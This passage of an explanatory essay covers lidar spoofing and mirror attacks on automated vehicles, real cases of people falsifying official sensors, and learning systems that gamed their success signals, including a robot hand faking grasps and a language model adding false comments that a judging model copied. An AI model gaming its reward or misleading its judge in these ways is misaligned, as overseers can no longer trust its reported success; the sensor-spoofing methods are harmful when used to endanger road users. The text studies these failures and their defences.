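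The result for the lidar with coded pulses is weaker. Between 20 and 30 m, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. From 30 m outwards, the attack had a clear effect. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower success rate at short range to their device sometimes failing to pick up the lidar's light. They may be right, but an attack's effect would also be hard to see when the software already misses the pedestrian half the time.

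Those greater distances still matter for safety. Braking from 60 km/h takes about 20 m, and a one-second reaction time adds nearly 17 m. A car that first detects the pedestrian at 30 m would therefore probably not stop in time.

The team also ran tests with the open-source driving software Autoware controlling a small development vehicle with an older lidar. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car. When the attack erased the mock car's lidar points, the vehicle drove into it at about 5 km/h. In a separate test, the vehicle was travelling at up to 15 km/h when it stopped for a wall that did not exist, and it stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

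No single test combined a newer lidar, high speed and software in control of the vehicle. A person drove the vehicle at 60 km/h, and the collision happened at walking pace. The team did not test a robotaxi in service. It warned the companies that run or develop highly automated cars, and acknowledged that they may have their own protections.

Sato and colleagues point out that hiding an object requires the attack to work for many scans in a row, while a false wall can cause hard braking after only a few. The same asymmetry applies to road signs. Random timing prevents the false-wall attack, so the attacker is left with hiding objects, which requires sustained success.

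### What a blinded car can do

Makers added random timing and pulse coding to stop neighbouring lidars from disturbing one another, and the security benefit was a side effect. Stronger codes need more pulses for each measurement, and therefore more laser light, which makers must keep safe for people's eyes. Sato and colleagues nevertheless urge makers to strengthen both features as far as they can.

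They also think a car could easily detect this kind of attack, because the random points look unlike any real scene. It could then slow down, as a human driver would in fog. How to recover safely depends on the situation, and they call it an open problem. Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025) later worked on detecting the attacks in *From Lab to Road*.

Detecting that lidar data is false does not recover the real scene. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that existing measures are not enough to prevent serious failures, such as missing a pedestrian. Once the lidar has turned the returning light into points, individual false points cannot be told from real ones, so the proposed method uses the full record of that light instead.

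*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) manipulates a lidar's output with electromagnetic interference rather than light. Other researchers used a similar method on the thermometer in the infant incubator.

### Mirrors

A mirror gets round pulse coding because it returns the lidar's own light. The echo carries the correct code and arrives after a genuine round trip, but the light has travelled along a bent path. The lidar assumes that it went straight out and back, so it reports the distance

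d = d₁ + d₂

where d₁ is the distance from the lidar to the mirror and d₂ is the distance from the mirror to whatever the light hit next. If a mirror stands 6 m ahead and reflects the light onto a wall 5 m away from it, the lidar reports a wall 11 m ahead, behind the mirror. Rebroadcasting a genuine GPS signal defeats signed satellite messages in a similar way.

In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), Yahia, Alla and colleagues used mirrors that cost about $60 in total. They put one between a stationary test car and a traffic cone four metres ahead. The cone disappeared from the lidar data at every mirror angle they tried. The mirror reflected the lidar beams onto the road, so the software recorded clear road where the cone stood.

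Other removal attacks leave noise or a gap in the data, but this one leaves neither. The mirror was a solid object in front of the car, though, and a camera or a human driver would have had a good chance of noticing it. The test shows that a lidar can miss both the mirror and what is behind it, but it covered only one cone at one distance, with the car standing still.

Yahia and colleagues also made the car detect a vehicle that was not there. They placed mirror tiles at the corner of a junction, and the reflected points appeared behind the mirrors. With two tiles, the software reported an unknown object. With four, it reported a car with 65 per cent confidence, and with six, the confidence rose to 74 per cent.

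They then let Autoware drive a converted production car towards the six tiles at 8 km/h. In every successful attack, the car stopped for the phantom. Depending on the angle of the mirrors, the phantom appeared either well before the turn or only a few metres away, and in the second case the car braked abruptly. In a simulation, the following car then hit it, but that result depends on how the researchers programmed the following car.

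Thermal cameras could expose the attack. In their images, the phantom's supposed position was as warm as the ground around it, and the mirror that hid the cone showed up as a cool rectangle on warm asphalt. Thermal cameras work less well for this on hot days, when everything has a similar temperature, and their resolution is too low to pick out a small or distant mirror.

For someone trying to fool a sensor that checks their work, mirrors are more suitable than lasers because they need no electronics, precise timing or knowledge of the software. A contractor who had to clear a loading bay could stand a mirror in front of the remaining pallets, and a lidar above the bay might register bare floor. Anyone who walked in could still see the mirror.

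### False positions from lidar

Robots also use lidar to work out where they are. The software compares each new scan with a stored map or with earlier scans and looks for the shift that makes them fit best. This is called scan matching. In a simplified version with movement in one direction only, the software chooses the shift s that minimises

Σ (xᵢ + s − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the measured position of point i and yᵢ is its position on the map. The best s is the average of the differences yᵢ − xᵢ. If 100 real points call for no shift and 50 false ones call for a shift of one metre, the software concludes that the robot is 33 cm from where it really is.

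Spoofing a lidar robot's position is harder in surroundings with many distinctive features, because most of the real lidar points indicate the same position. It is easier in a long bare corridor, where the walls look the same from every point along it. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) introduces a score for how vulnerable scan matching is to spoofing and uses it to guide the attack. It also claims to be the first to spoof a lidar robot's own position over a long journey in the real world.

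*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to cities and building interiors, where earlier methods often failed. It uses false points that change over time in a coordinated way to exploit scan matching.

As a defence, Nagata and colleagues compare the position estimated from lidar with dead reckoning from the robot's inertial sensors, which measure its acceleration and rotation. Most such robots already have these sensors. The researchers report that the check detects the attacks accurately and largely corrects the position. A laser cannot mislead inertial sensors because they don't rely on outside signals. But their errors grow with time, so a slow enough attack might go undetected, as one did on the yacht.

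A false position can also make a failed task look successful. If a delivery company pays for each parcel its robot reports taking to the right address, the robot only has to appear to be at that address to trigger the payment.

### From a false reading to a wrong manoeuvre

Zhang and colleagues selected 121 papers on sensor attacks for their 2025 survey. For each attack they analysed, they drew a graph of how a sensor error could spread and lead to a wrong manoeuvre. Each node is an error, such as a false obstacle, and each link gives the condition under which that error causes the next one.

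Their worked example is a phantom car ahead that makes a self-driving car brake. The direct method requires a phantom less than five metres away, which they consider difficult to produce against modern lidars and detectors. An indirect method looks easier. The attacker places a moving phantom further away and maintains it for several scans. The tracking software then follows it, the prediction software calculates that it will cross the car's path, and the car brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision.

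Each stage of the software can weaken or strengthen an error. When a camera and a lidar disagree, combining their data may discard the false reading. Tracking can strengthen an error by filling in frames in which the attack failed, so a false object that appears in most frames can end up in all of them. A car's memory of a false sign helps the attacker in a similar way.

The survey identifies 12 such routes that earlier researchers had overlooked, and small experiments confirmed several of them. The rest are expert judgments about what is feasible. Two specialists drew each graph independently and then resolved their disagreements, and 15 other researchers gave feedback. The graphs show which conditions an attack must meet, but not how often an attack would meet them on a real road.

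The survey also covers only vehicles whose software works in separate stages, such as detecting, tracking and planning. It leaves out newer systems in which a single model turns sensor data into driving decisions. Such systems may have no separate tracker to fool and no check between stages to catch an error.

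## 2015 to 2026: People and firms that falsified the sensors judging them

People who falsify the sensors used to judge them can usually do so with simple methods, without lasers or optimised stickers. Since 2015, courts and regulators have dealt with officials who stuffed cotton into air monitors and hauliers who fitted cheap electronic boxes to their lorries. In 2026, French police began investigating whether someone had warmed an airport thermometer to win a bet.

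### Two warm evenings in Paris

Polymarket is an online platform where people bet on future events, such as the highest temperature in Paris on a given day. Until 19 April 2026, it settled the Paris bets with a single thermometer belonging to Météo-France, the national weather service. The thermometer stood near the perimeter of Charles de Gaulle airport, according to Euronews (2026).

On the evening of 6 April, the reading rose by about 4 °C in 12 minutes to 22.5 °C and then returned to normal. These figures come from Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), a Greek report that relays reporting by the French broadcaster BFMTV. Other accounts put the peak at 21 or 22 °C.

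The second jump, on 15 April, is better documented. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and began to fall as usual. It then rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. None of the neighbouring stations recorded either jump.

Humidity at the station fell abruptly at about the same time. Relative humidity is the water vapour in the air as a share of the most it can hold, and warmer air can hold more. Heating air from 16.9 to 21.9 °C without adding moisture lowers a relative humidity of 60 per cent to about 44 per cent. An electrical fault in the thermometer alone would probably not have affected the humidity reading, so the drop suggests that the air around the instruments was warm, as it would be under the heating contractor's desk lamp. A fault that affected both instruments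 could have had a similar effect.

### What the bets paid

On 15 April, one trader bet that the day's highest temperature would not be 18 °C. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) gives the stake as $119 and the profit as $21,398. A winning share on Polymarket pays $1, so the trader bought about 21,500 shares at roughly half a cent each. That price implied a more than 99 per cent chance that 18 °C would remain the day's high.

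Traders were so sure because the warmest part of the day was over. But no later reading can lower a daily maximum, so a few minutes of warm air were enough to change the result. If the bets had depended on the average temperature over 24 hours, readings 5 °C too high for 20 minutes would have raised it by only 0.07 °C.

The thermometer only had to show 19 °C for the trader to win, but it went almost three degrees higher, which made the jump much easier to notice.

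The total winnings are uncertain. BFMTV reports about $14,000 for the first evening and $20,000 for the second, or $34,000 together. Euronews reports almost €30,000 for the first evening alone, but this is probably the total for both evenings converted into euros. *French police probe alleged tampering with weather sensor to win bets* (Down, 2026) reports that three accounts made more than $280,000 by betting that the temperature would reach 19 °C on 15 April. BFMTV's smaller total may cover only the accounts that drew suspicion. Nobody has shown that the holders of the three accounts knew of any tampering.

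People bet about $1.4 million on the two contracts combined, according to Insurance Journal. Each drew more than twice the usual amount for a Paris temperature contract that month.

### How people noticed

Members of Infoclimat, an association of French weather enthusiasts, reported both jumps to Météo-France, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026). The Independent reports that before suspecting fraud, they considered a drifting sensor or a maintenance problem, and quotes an Infoclimat administrator who attributed the readings to work on the station's shelter.

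Ruben Hallali, a former Météo-France meteorologist, also reported the anomaly. His company certifies parametric insurance, which pays out without proof of loss when a measured quantity such as rainfall passes a set level. He was watching the airport's readings closely because his clients' payments depended on them.

Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station. The service then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. It cited "physical findings on one of our instruments" but has not described them. The offence carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000, according to Ta Nea.

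On 19 April, Polymarket switched to a thermometer at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. It did not cancel the contracts or refund the losers. Critics objected that the bets still depended on a single data provider. The middle reading from three stations would be harder to falsify. If two stations read 18 and 19 °C, heating the third cannot raise the middle reading above 19 °C.

The airport uses the same readings to choose runways and plan take-offs. Hallali warned that false readings could be dangerous, so someone trying only to win a bet might also have put aircraft at risk.

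### What remains unproven

Météo-France has not publicly said what caused the jumps. Hallali thinks the most likely explanation is a heating device near the sensor, and another meteorologist, Paul Marquis, found the readings hard to explain without deliberate interference. The hairdryer and the cigarette lighter in many headlines come from speculation on internet forums.

Nor has anyone shown that the winners were responsible. In a betting market, a surprising result always makes money for somebody, so the existence of a winner proves little. The timing and size of the bets are more suspicious. The French firm Bubblemaps found that the trader bought the shares shortly before the second jump and staked about 20 times the usual amount. The trader later deleted the account. The big winner on 6 April had opened an account only days earlier. But Down notes that the trader who won on 15 April had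 also bet on the weather in Seoul and Toronto, as a regular weather gambler might.

On 4 May, the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation. *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), published on 17 July by the French gambling regulator, ANJ, still says only that weather sensors "may have been hacked" and mentions no arrest or charge. On 16 July, ANJ had ordered internet providers to block Polymarket on the grounds that the site promotes illegal gambling. ANJ also said that Polymarket did not verify the identity of its French and European users, which may make it harder to find out who placed the bets.

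### Blocked gauges and filtered air

The US government subsidises crop insurance that pays farmers when less rain than usual falls in their area. According to the US Department of Justice, two Colorado farmers, Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, tampered with and damaged rain gauges in the south-east of the state between July 2016 and June 2017 so that the gauges would record too little rain and the farmers could collect insurance money.

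Damaging a sensor usually leaves a gap in the data, but a rain gauge that collects no water reads zero, which is a valid reading on most days. The false zeros stood out only when it rained. Newser's *Ranchers Fake a Drought, End Up Behind Bars* describes how weather experts in Colorado and Kansas wondered why gauges in remote places recorded almost no rain on stormy days.

The farmers' accomplice, a farmhand whom The Colorado Sun (2024) calls disgruntled, had the job of tampering with some of the gauges. Both farmers pleaded guilty. Esch served two months in prison and Jagers six, and they agreed to pay more than $6.5 million.

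In the Chinese city of Xi'an, environmental officials tampered with air-quality sensors. China's central government ranks cities by air quality, partly using readings that automatic stations send directly to Beijing. When one of these stations moved to a new site in early 2016, the head of the district's monitoring office kept a key and noted its computer's password. He and his colleagues then went in repeatedly and stuffed cotton yarn into the air inlet. The cotton trapped some of the dust, so the instrument correctly measured air that was cleaner than the air outside.

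The national monitoring centre noticed during a routine review in March 2016 that the station's readings were unusually low. The officials had the station's surveillance video deleted, but in 2017 a court jailed seven people for between 15 and 22 months for damaging a computer information system. French and Chinese law both treat physical interference with a sensor as a computer offence, even if the culprit never touched the software.

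The sentences did not stop officials in Linfen, another polluted Chinese city. Between April 2017 and March 2018, people working for the head of its environmental bureau interfered with six stations more than 100 times by blocking the inlets and spraying water around them. China's environment ministry eventually noticed the abnormal data. In 2018, a court convicted 16 people and gave the former head of the bureau a two-year sentence. The ministry had been receiving readings from all six stations during the scheme, but falsifying every station in a city removes the most obvious cross-check, comparing one station with its neighbours.

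### Lorries that report clean exhaust

Vehicle owners have the easiest access to the sensors that monitor them. Most modern diesel lorries inject a urea solution, sold in Europe as AdBlue, into the exhaust to turn nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, into nitrogen and water. Sensors check that the system works, and if it fails or the fluid runs out, the engine's computer reduces the lorry's power.

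An emulator is a small electronic device that sends the computer the messages it would receive from a working system, so the owner can stop buying fluid and repairing the equipment. The sensors may still be accurate, but the emulator's messages replace their readings on the way to the computer, much as Stuxnet's recording replaced the pressure readings at Natanz. Using an emulator takes far less skill than Stuxnet did because one manufacturer can solve the technical problem for thousands of buyers.

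The savings are modest. A lorry that burns 36,000 litres of diesel a year uses roughly 1,800 litres of fluid, or about 5 per cent of the diesel volume. If the fluid costs 40 cents a litre, the owner saves about €700 a year, plus any repair costs he avoids.

Between August and November 2017, Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency searched 3,735 lorries at the roadside and found emulators in 293 of them, or 7.8 per cent. The true share could be lower if examiners stopped lorries they already suspected, or higher if they missed well-hidden devices. Examiners who measured the exhaust itself would not need to find the device, because an emulator changes only what the lorry's own computer receives.

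### Odometers

An odometer counts the distance a car has travelled, and buyers use it to judge how worn the car is. Most modern cars store the total in electronic memory. A dishonest seller already has the car, so he needs only a few minutes and a tool that rewrites the total, or somebody who owns one. The false value then lasts until the car is scrapped.

In 2002, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that a car had about a 3.5 per cent chance of having its odometer rolled back during its first 11 years. It estimated that more than 450,000 cars a year were sold with false readings, which cost buyers over $1 billion, or more than $2,000 a car. The agency based its estimate on successive mileage records for a sample of cars. A later record with a lower mileage indicates either a rollback or a clerical error.

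The method misses rollbacks that don't contradict an earlier record. If records show 30,000 miles and then nothing until the car has done 90,000, a seller can set the odometer to 50,000 without conflicting with any of them. Estimates for Europe are higher and vary more widely. In 2018, the European Parliament cited studies that put the share of tampered cars at 5 to 12 per cent in domestic sales and 30 to 50 per cent in cross-border sales. Buyers often can't see a car's foreign records, which makes cross-border fraud easier to commit and its rate harder to measure.

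### Ships that misreport themselves

Some ships falsify the positions they broadcast over AIS, the ships' identification radio, though many ships with false AIS positions are victims of someone else's spoofing. AIS has no authentication, so a captain can feed the transmitter a false position, without counterfeiting satellite signals, while navigating by an accurate receiver.

Some crews falsify the positions their ships broadcast to hide fishing in closed waters or trade that breaks sanctions. In 2023, *The New York Times* reported that the tanker *Cathay Phoenix* had broadcast a position off Japan while satellite pictures showed it at Kozmino, a Russian oil terminal. Western insurers are barred from covering cargoes of Russian oil sold above a fixed price, so a false track could protect the profit on the cargo without losing the ship its insurance.

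Satellites that receive AIS offer another cross-check, because the curve of the Earth limits their reach too. A satellite at height h can hear ships only within a distance

D = R · arccos( R / (R + h) )

along the ground, where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and the angle is in radians. At a height of 600 km, D is about 2,700 km. If a satellite over the Gulf picks up a ship that claims to be off Brazil, the claim must be false. This test would not have exposed the *Cathay Phoenix*, because Kozmino and the sea off Japan are close enough for one satellite to hear both.

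### Cars that behaved for the test

In the best-known emissions fraud, Volkswagen changed how its diesel cars ran during official tests, without falsifying any readings. On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised the test, which regulators run on rollers to a fixed pattern of speeds. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers, and switched the exhaust controls fully on. On the road, it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal amount of nitrogen oxides.

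The test equipment was accurate and the exhaust really was clean while it was measuring, so a better or more secure instrument would not have caught the cheating. In Everitt and colleagues' terms this is gaming, like the contractor who heats the office only at nine o'clock. Lorry emulators, by contrast, falsify the reading all the time but do nothing to the exhaust, so an ordinary measurement at the tailpipe would expose them.

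Researchers at West Virginia University caught Volkswagen after driving diesel cars on public roads with portable measuring equipment in 2013. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the emissions limit on the road, although the cars passed on the rollers in a California laboratory. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year, and admitted using software to cheat the laboratory tests only when regulators threatened not to approve its new models.

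Volkswagen's emissions cheat required control over the car's design, skilled engineers and the silence of many people. It covered model years 2009 to 2015 in the United States, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. The cheat let the company sell these cars without paying for exhaust controls that worked all the time. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. Since September 2017, the European Union has required on-road tests for new car models, partly because a car can recognise test rollers more easily than an ordinary road.

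### The cases compared

The table's skill and cost entries are rough judgments because investigators seldom published figures. The Paris row assumes the suspected tampering took place.

| Case | Access | Skill | Cost | Duration | Gain | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris thermometer (suspected) | Sensor near the airport perimeter | Little | Trivial | Minutes, on two evenings | About $34,000, perhaps more | Enthusiasts and a meteorologist noticed the jumps |
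| Colorado rain gauges | Remote gauges | Little | Low | About a year | Millions in insurance payments | Dry gauges on stormy days |
| Xi'an air monitors | Key and password | Little | Trivial | Weeks | Better pollution figures | Routine review of the data |
| Linfen air monitors | Stations in the officials' own city | Little | Low | Nearly a year | Better pollution figures | Ministry noticed abnormal data |
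| Lorry emulators | Owner's lorry | Little for the buyer | Low | As long as fitted | Hundreds of euros a year | Roadside searches |
| Odometers | Seller's car | Little with the right tool | Low | Rest of the car's life | Over $2,000 a car | Conflicting mileage records |
| False AIS positions | Captain's ship | Moderate | Low compared with the cargo | One voyage or more | Sanctioned or illegal trade | Satellite pictures |
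| Volkswagen | Maker's own software | High | Small per car | Model years 2009 to 2015 | Sales of about 11 million cars | Tests on the road |

In six of the eight cases, the culprits owned the sensor or device, or had authority over the area where its stations stood. They needed less precision than the attackers in the laser experiments, since the officials in Xi'an needed only a lower number and the Paris trader needed any number other than 18. The cases differ more clearly in how long the falsification had to last. A daily maximum can change in minutes, while an insurance policy or an annual ranking depends on months of readings.

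In each case, somebody compared the signal with evidence that the culprit had not falsified. The sensors' own checks are not known to have exposed any of these cases.

### The cheats nobody found

Known cases are a biased sample because they leave out cheats who were never caught. If N people cheat and each has a probability d of being caught, the expected number of known cases is N · d. Fifty known cases could come from 100 cheats who each had a 50% chance of being caught, or from 5,000 who each had a 1% chance.

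Known cases may also differ from hidden ones. If 100 people cheat clumsily and 100 cheat carefully, and investigators catch half of the clumsy ones and 1 per cent of the careful ones, they will know of about 51 cases, 50 of them clumsy. They may then conclude that most cheats are clumsy, although only half are.

People noticed when the Paris thermometer jumped 5 °C, but if someone had added a single degree on a warm afternoon, it might have looked like normal weather. Smaller winnings would also have drawn less attention. No public evidence shows whether anyone has rigged bets this way in Paris or elsewhere, so the number of rigged temperature bets beyond the two known evenings is unknown.

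Failed attempts are also missing from these cases. A person who heats a thermometer too briefly to change the recorded maximum loses the bet, and nobody investigates. The cases therefore can't show what share of attempts succeed, and the known winnings probably exceed the average gain per attempt. They do show that people with ordinary skills have falsified official readings for months at a time, and that a modest reward can be enough motive.

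Measuring the rate of tampering requires checking vehicles or stations whether or not anyone suspects them. The American odometer study comes closest to this among these cases, and the British lorry searches would too if examiners had chosen the lorries at random. Random checks provide evidence about the rate even when they find no cheats. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cheats in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when p is 3/n. An inspector who checked 300 randomly chosen stations and found no tampering could therefore be fairly confident that the rate was below 1 per cent.

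An unannounced inspection can reveal tampering only if it is present that day and the inspector's checks can detect it. Cotton in an air inlet would still be there when the inspector arrived, but a heat source held near a thermometer for ten minutes would be gone.

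## 2002 to 2026: Learning machines that falsified their own success signal

There is less evidence about machines that falsify their success signals than about people who do, and most of it comes from simulated robots and computer games. The best-known example is imaginary. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, and suggests that it might close its eyes. An experiment with real electronics had produced something similar in 2002.

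### A circuit that borrowed its signal

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate. An evolutionary algorithm starts from random designs, scores each one, combines and slightly changes the best, and repeats this for many generations. Layzell's algorithm tested every design on real hardware, using ten transistors on a board of electronic switches that a computer could reset in under a millisecond.

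The target was 25,000 swings a second. Engineers normally set the pace of an oscillator with a capacitor, but large capacitors are expensive to add to a chip, so Layzell left them out. Transistors alone are very unlikely to start oscillating by chance, and early trials that rewarded only oscillation gave the algorithm nothing to build on. He therefore gave some credit for any output voltage, even noise. The score was

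score = a + k · (fₘᵢₙ / fₘₐₓ) · (f₀ − |f₀ − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency and f₀ is the target frequency. The lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over two milliseconds are fₘᵢₙ and fₘₐₓ, so their ratio rewards a steady output. The constant k converts frequency into volts and sets the target at 3 volts. At 60 Hz or below, only a counted towards the score, because British mains wiring gives off a 50 Hz hum and Layzell did not want to reward circuits for picking it up.

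Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. But an oscilloscope showed that some high-scoring circuits had a weak output whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, with the metal tracks on the board acting as an aerial. The signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to score well. For example, a circuit that passed on a steady signal of 24,000 oscillations a second at 0.03 volts would score 2.91, while a true oscillator with an output of 0.1 volts would score 3.1.

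The measuring equipment correctly detected a signal at the output. The mistake was to assume that the circuit had generated it, just as the landlord assumed that warm air around the thermometer meant a warm room.

Other circuits depended on laboratory equipment without producing a false success. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope that measured them as a connection to ground and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

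An evolutionary algorithm has no model of the laboratory and keeps whatever scores well, so the experiment shows that a search can falsify a physical success signal without any plan to do so. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Bird and Layzell do not say how many circuits were radios. A second instrument soon exposed the circuits.

### The hand between the camera and the object

In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the written score with human judgment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People without special training watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. A program looked for the reward that best explained their choices, and the agent learned to maximise it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), teaching a simulated figure to do a backflip took about 900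 of these choices and less than an hour of a person's time.

A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to move between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

The trick works because a single camera records direction but not distance. A point that lies X metres to one side of the camera's line of sight, at a distance of Z metres, appears in the picture at

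u = F · X / Z

where F depends on the lens. A fingertip 10 cm to the side and 1 m away has the same u as an object 20 cm to the side and 2 m away. They touch in the picture although they are about a metre apart.

The learner repeated movements that looked like grasps because they won comparisons. It needed no information about the judges. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people see depth. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how often the hand had only appeared to grasp.

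### How a robot reaches a picture that passes

On a real robot, it is hard to write a program that can tell whether a cloth is lying properly over a box. Researchers can instead train a reward classifier on pictures of finished and unfinished work. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, set the robot's reward to

r = log p(success | image)

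where p is the probability that the classifier gives to success. A picture with a probability of 0.01 earns −4.6, one with 0.9 earns −0.11, and one with 0.99 earns −0.01. The reward often rises smoothly as the robot gets closer to the goal, which helps it learn.

The classifier has learned only from its training pictures and may misjudge others. A score that is too low does limited damage because the robot tries something else, but the robot will seek out a score that is too high. If a neatly draped cloth scores 0.9 and a view in which the arm hides most of the box happens to score 0.99, the robot gets a higher score by hiding the box, and the better it learns, the more reliably it will do so.

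A low error rate is therefore not very reassuring. Singh and colleagues expect a typical training run to collect tens or even hundreds of thousands of images. If the classifier wrongly passes one failed state in 10,000, a run that includes 50,000 failed states will produce about five false successes. The classifier would look almost perfect on a random test set, yet the robot could keep returning to those five states.

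The robot needs only the reward after each attempt, whereas the researchers who designed stickers to fool cameras usually needed a copy of the network. But the robot can use only images that its own movements can produce, which rules out most printed patterns. Singh and colleagues write that the degree of exploitation depends strongly on the failure examples in the training set, and that only a set covering every possible situation would prevent it altogether.

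### Teaching the classifier about its mistakes

VICE, a method published in 2018, adds the missing failures during training. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the program labels every state the robot visits as a failure, adds it to the training set and updates the classifier after each round. If the robot has found a false success, the next update trains the classifier to treat that picture as a failure.

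This also labels real successes as failures. The classifier can cope because the user's examples of success stay in the training set with the opposite label. If the set contains equal numbers of the user's examples and the robot's pictures, the best possible classifier gives a picture s the probability

p(s) = e(s) / (e(s) + v(s))

Here e(s) is the share of the user's examples that look like s, and v(s) is the share of the robot's pictures that do. A false success appears in none of the examples, so its probability falls to zero however often the robot visits it. A real success that makes up 20 per cent of both groups gets a probability of one half, so it still earns the higher reward.

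According to Singh and colleagues, VICE usually needs about 50,000 pictures of success when it learns from images, and millions of steps of practice, which may be impractical on a real robot. They modified it to reuse old experience and, at regular intervals, to ask a person whether the highest-scoring unlabelled picture shows a success.

Singh and colleagues found that the more common approach, asking about the pictures on which the classifier is least certain, did not work very well. The classifier only needs to avoid false successes, not every error, and false successes are found among the high scores. The team reports that with 25 to 75 questions per run, a real robot learned to push mugs onto a coaster, place books on a shelf and drape a cloth over an object in one to four hours.

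However, the person sees the same picture as the classifier. Anyone would recognise an arm blocking the view, but the simulated hand fooled people who watched clips of it. Someone looking at the table itself would be a better check.

By 2024, Luo, Hu and colleagues could train robots on real tasks in 25 to 50 minutes on average, with perfect or near-perfect success rates. For one task, inserting a component into a circuit board, the program calculated the reward from the position of the robot's arm instead of using a classifier, assuming that the gripper was holding the part firmly. An arm that had dropped the part but moved to the right place would presumably have received the reward too.

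In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier for each task, using data collected beforehand, to judge success from camera images. People also gave the robot 20 to 30 demonstrations and took over the controls when it needed correcting. After one to two and a half hours of training, it reached near-perfect success rates on almost all tasks, which included assembling a shelf and a car dashboard. A classifier's errors therefore do not always ruin training, but a robot that keeps learning for a year will come across many more unusual images than one that trains for a few hours.

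Demonstrations may also help because a robot that reaches real success early has less need to explore other behaviour. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases in which learning systems surprised researchers, describes a similar case in the computer game Minecraft. An agent could make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it by clicking on a recipe and closing the window at the right moment, and the reward function counted this as success. An agent first trained on the opening minutes of human games, in which players make their tools properly, did not develop this habit. The researchers hypothesize that its better grasp of the basics prevented it.

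Using a general-purpose AI model as the judge changes what can go wrong. In another case that Dharna and colleagues describe, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another sorted them by the skills they required. The first began adding false comments about the skills the code used, and the second copied those claims. The researchers solved this by showing the judge only the code. This happened in software, but a model that judges camera images could make a similar mistake if it relied on writing in the scene, such as a label on a box.

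### Two worlds that look the same

These remedies all bring in information from outside the robot's own rewards. Two years before the paper on reward tampering, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked whether a learner could manage without it. They give each state s a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the learner observes

R̂(s) = Cₛ(R(s))

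where Cₛ describes how the reading in that state distorts the truth. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum. They measure failure by regret, the true reward that the robot misses compared with an ideal robot that knows the truth.

Suppose the robot has 100 hours to divide between the shower and the kitchen, where it can bake cakes. Its sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. These readings may be correct, or the shower may be worthless and short-circuit the sensor while a fault in the kitchen hides the full value of the cakes. The robot gets the same readings either way. If it spends n hours in the shower, it misses 100 − n hours of reward in the first case and n hours in the second. So for any n, it misses at least 50 of a possible 100 hours of reward in one of the two cases.

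The general proof uses the same mirror image. For every possible world there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the distortions change so that the robot's observations stay the same. The robot therefore acts the same way in both worlds, and it misses in one any reward it gains in the other. Its worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret, and no amount of experience or reasoning can bring it lower.

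The theorem allows any distortion, which is a very pessimistic assumption, so Everitt and colleagues tried easier conditions. They limited the number of states that give false readings, included plenty of good states, and let the robot go anywhere and stay there. Two kinds of learner still failed in some worlds: one that maximised the observed reward, and one that used it only as evidence about the true reward. With n states that might be faulty, both could lose an average of 1 − 1/n in true reward per step, which is 0.9 with ten such states.

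The robot learns a state's reward only by being in that state. When a faulty state gives a high reading, no other state provides information that could contradict it.

### Readings from somewhere else

The outcome changes if the robot can also learn about a state while it is elsewhere, for example from a person's evaluation or a story. Suppose again that there are two places, at most one of which gives false readings to a robot standing in it.

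| What the robot observes | True rewards that remain possible (kitchen, shower) |
|---|---|
| In the kitchen: kitchen 0. In the shower: shower 1. | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 1 |
| In each place: kitchen 0, shower 1. | 0 and 1 |

In the first case, the readings rule out only one of the four combinations. In the second, any other combination would make both places faulty, so only one is possible. If the two places disagree about the shower, one of them is faulty, but the robot can't determine which. A third place settles it by majority vote. In general, if at most q places are faulty, more than 2q readings of the same state are enough, because the correct ones outnumber the false ones. A single reading from a place known to be reliable is also enough.

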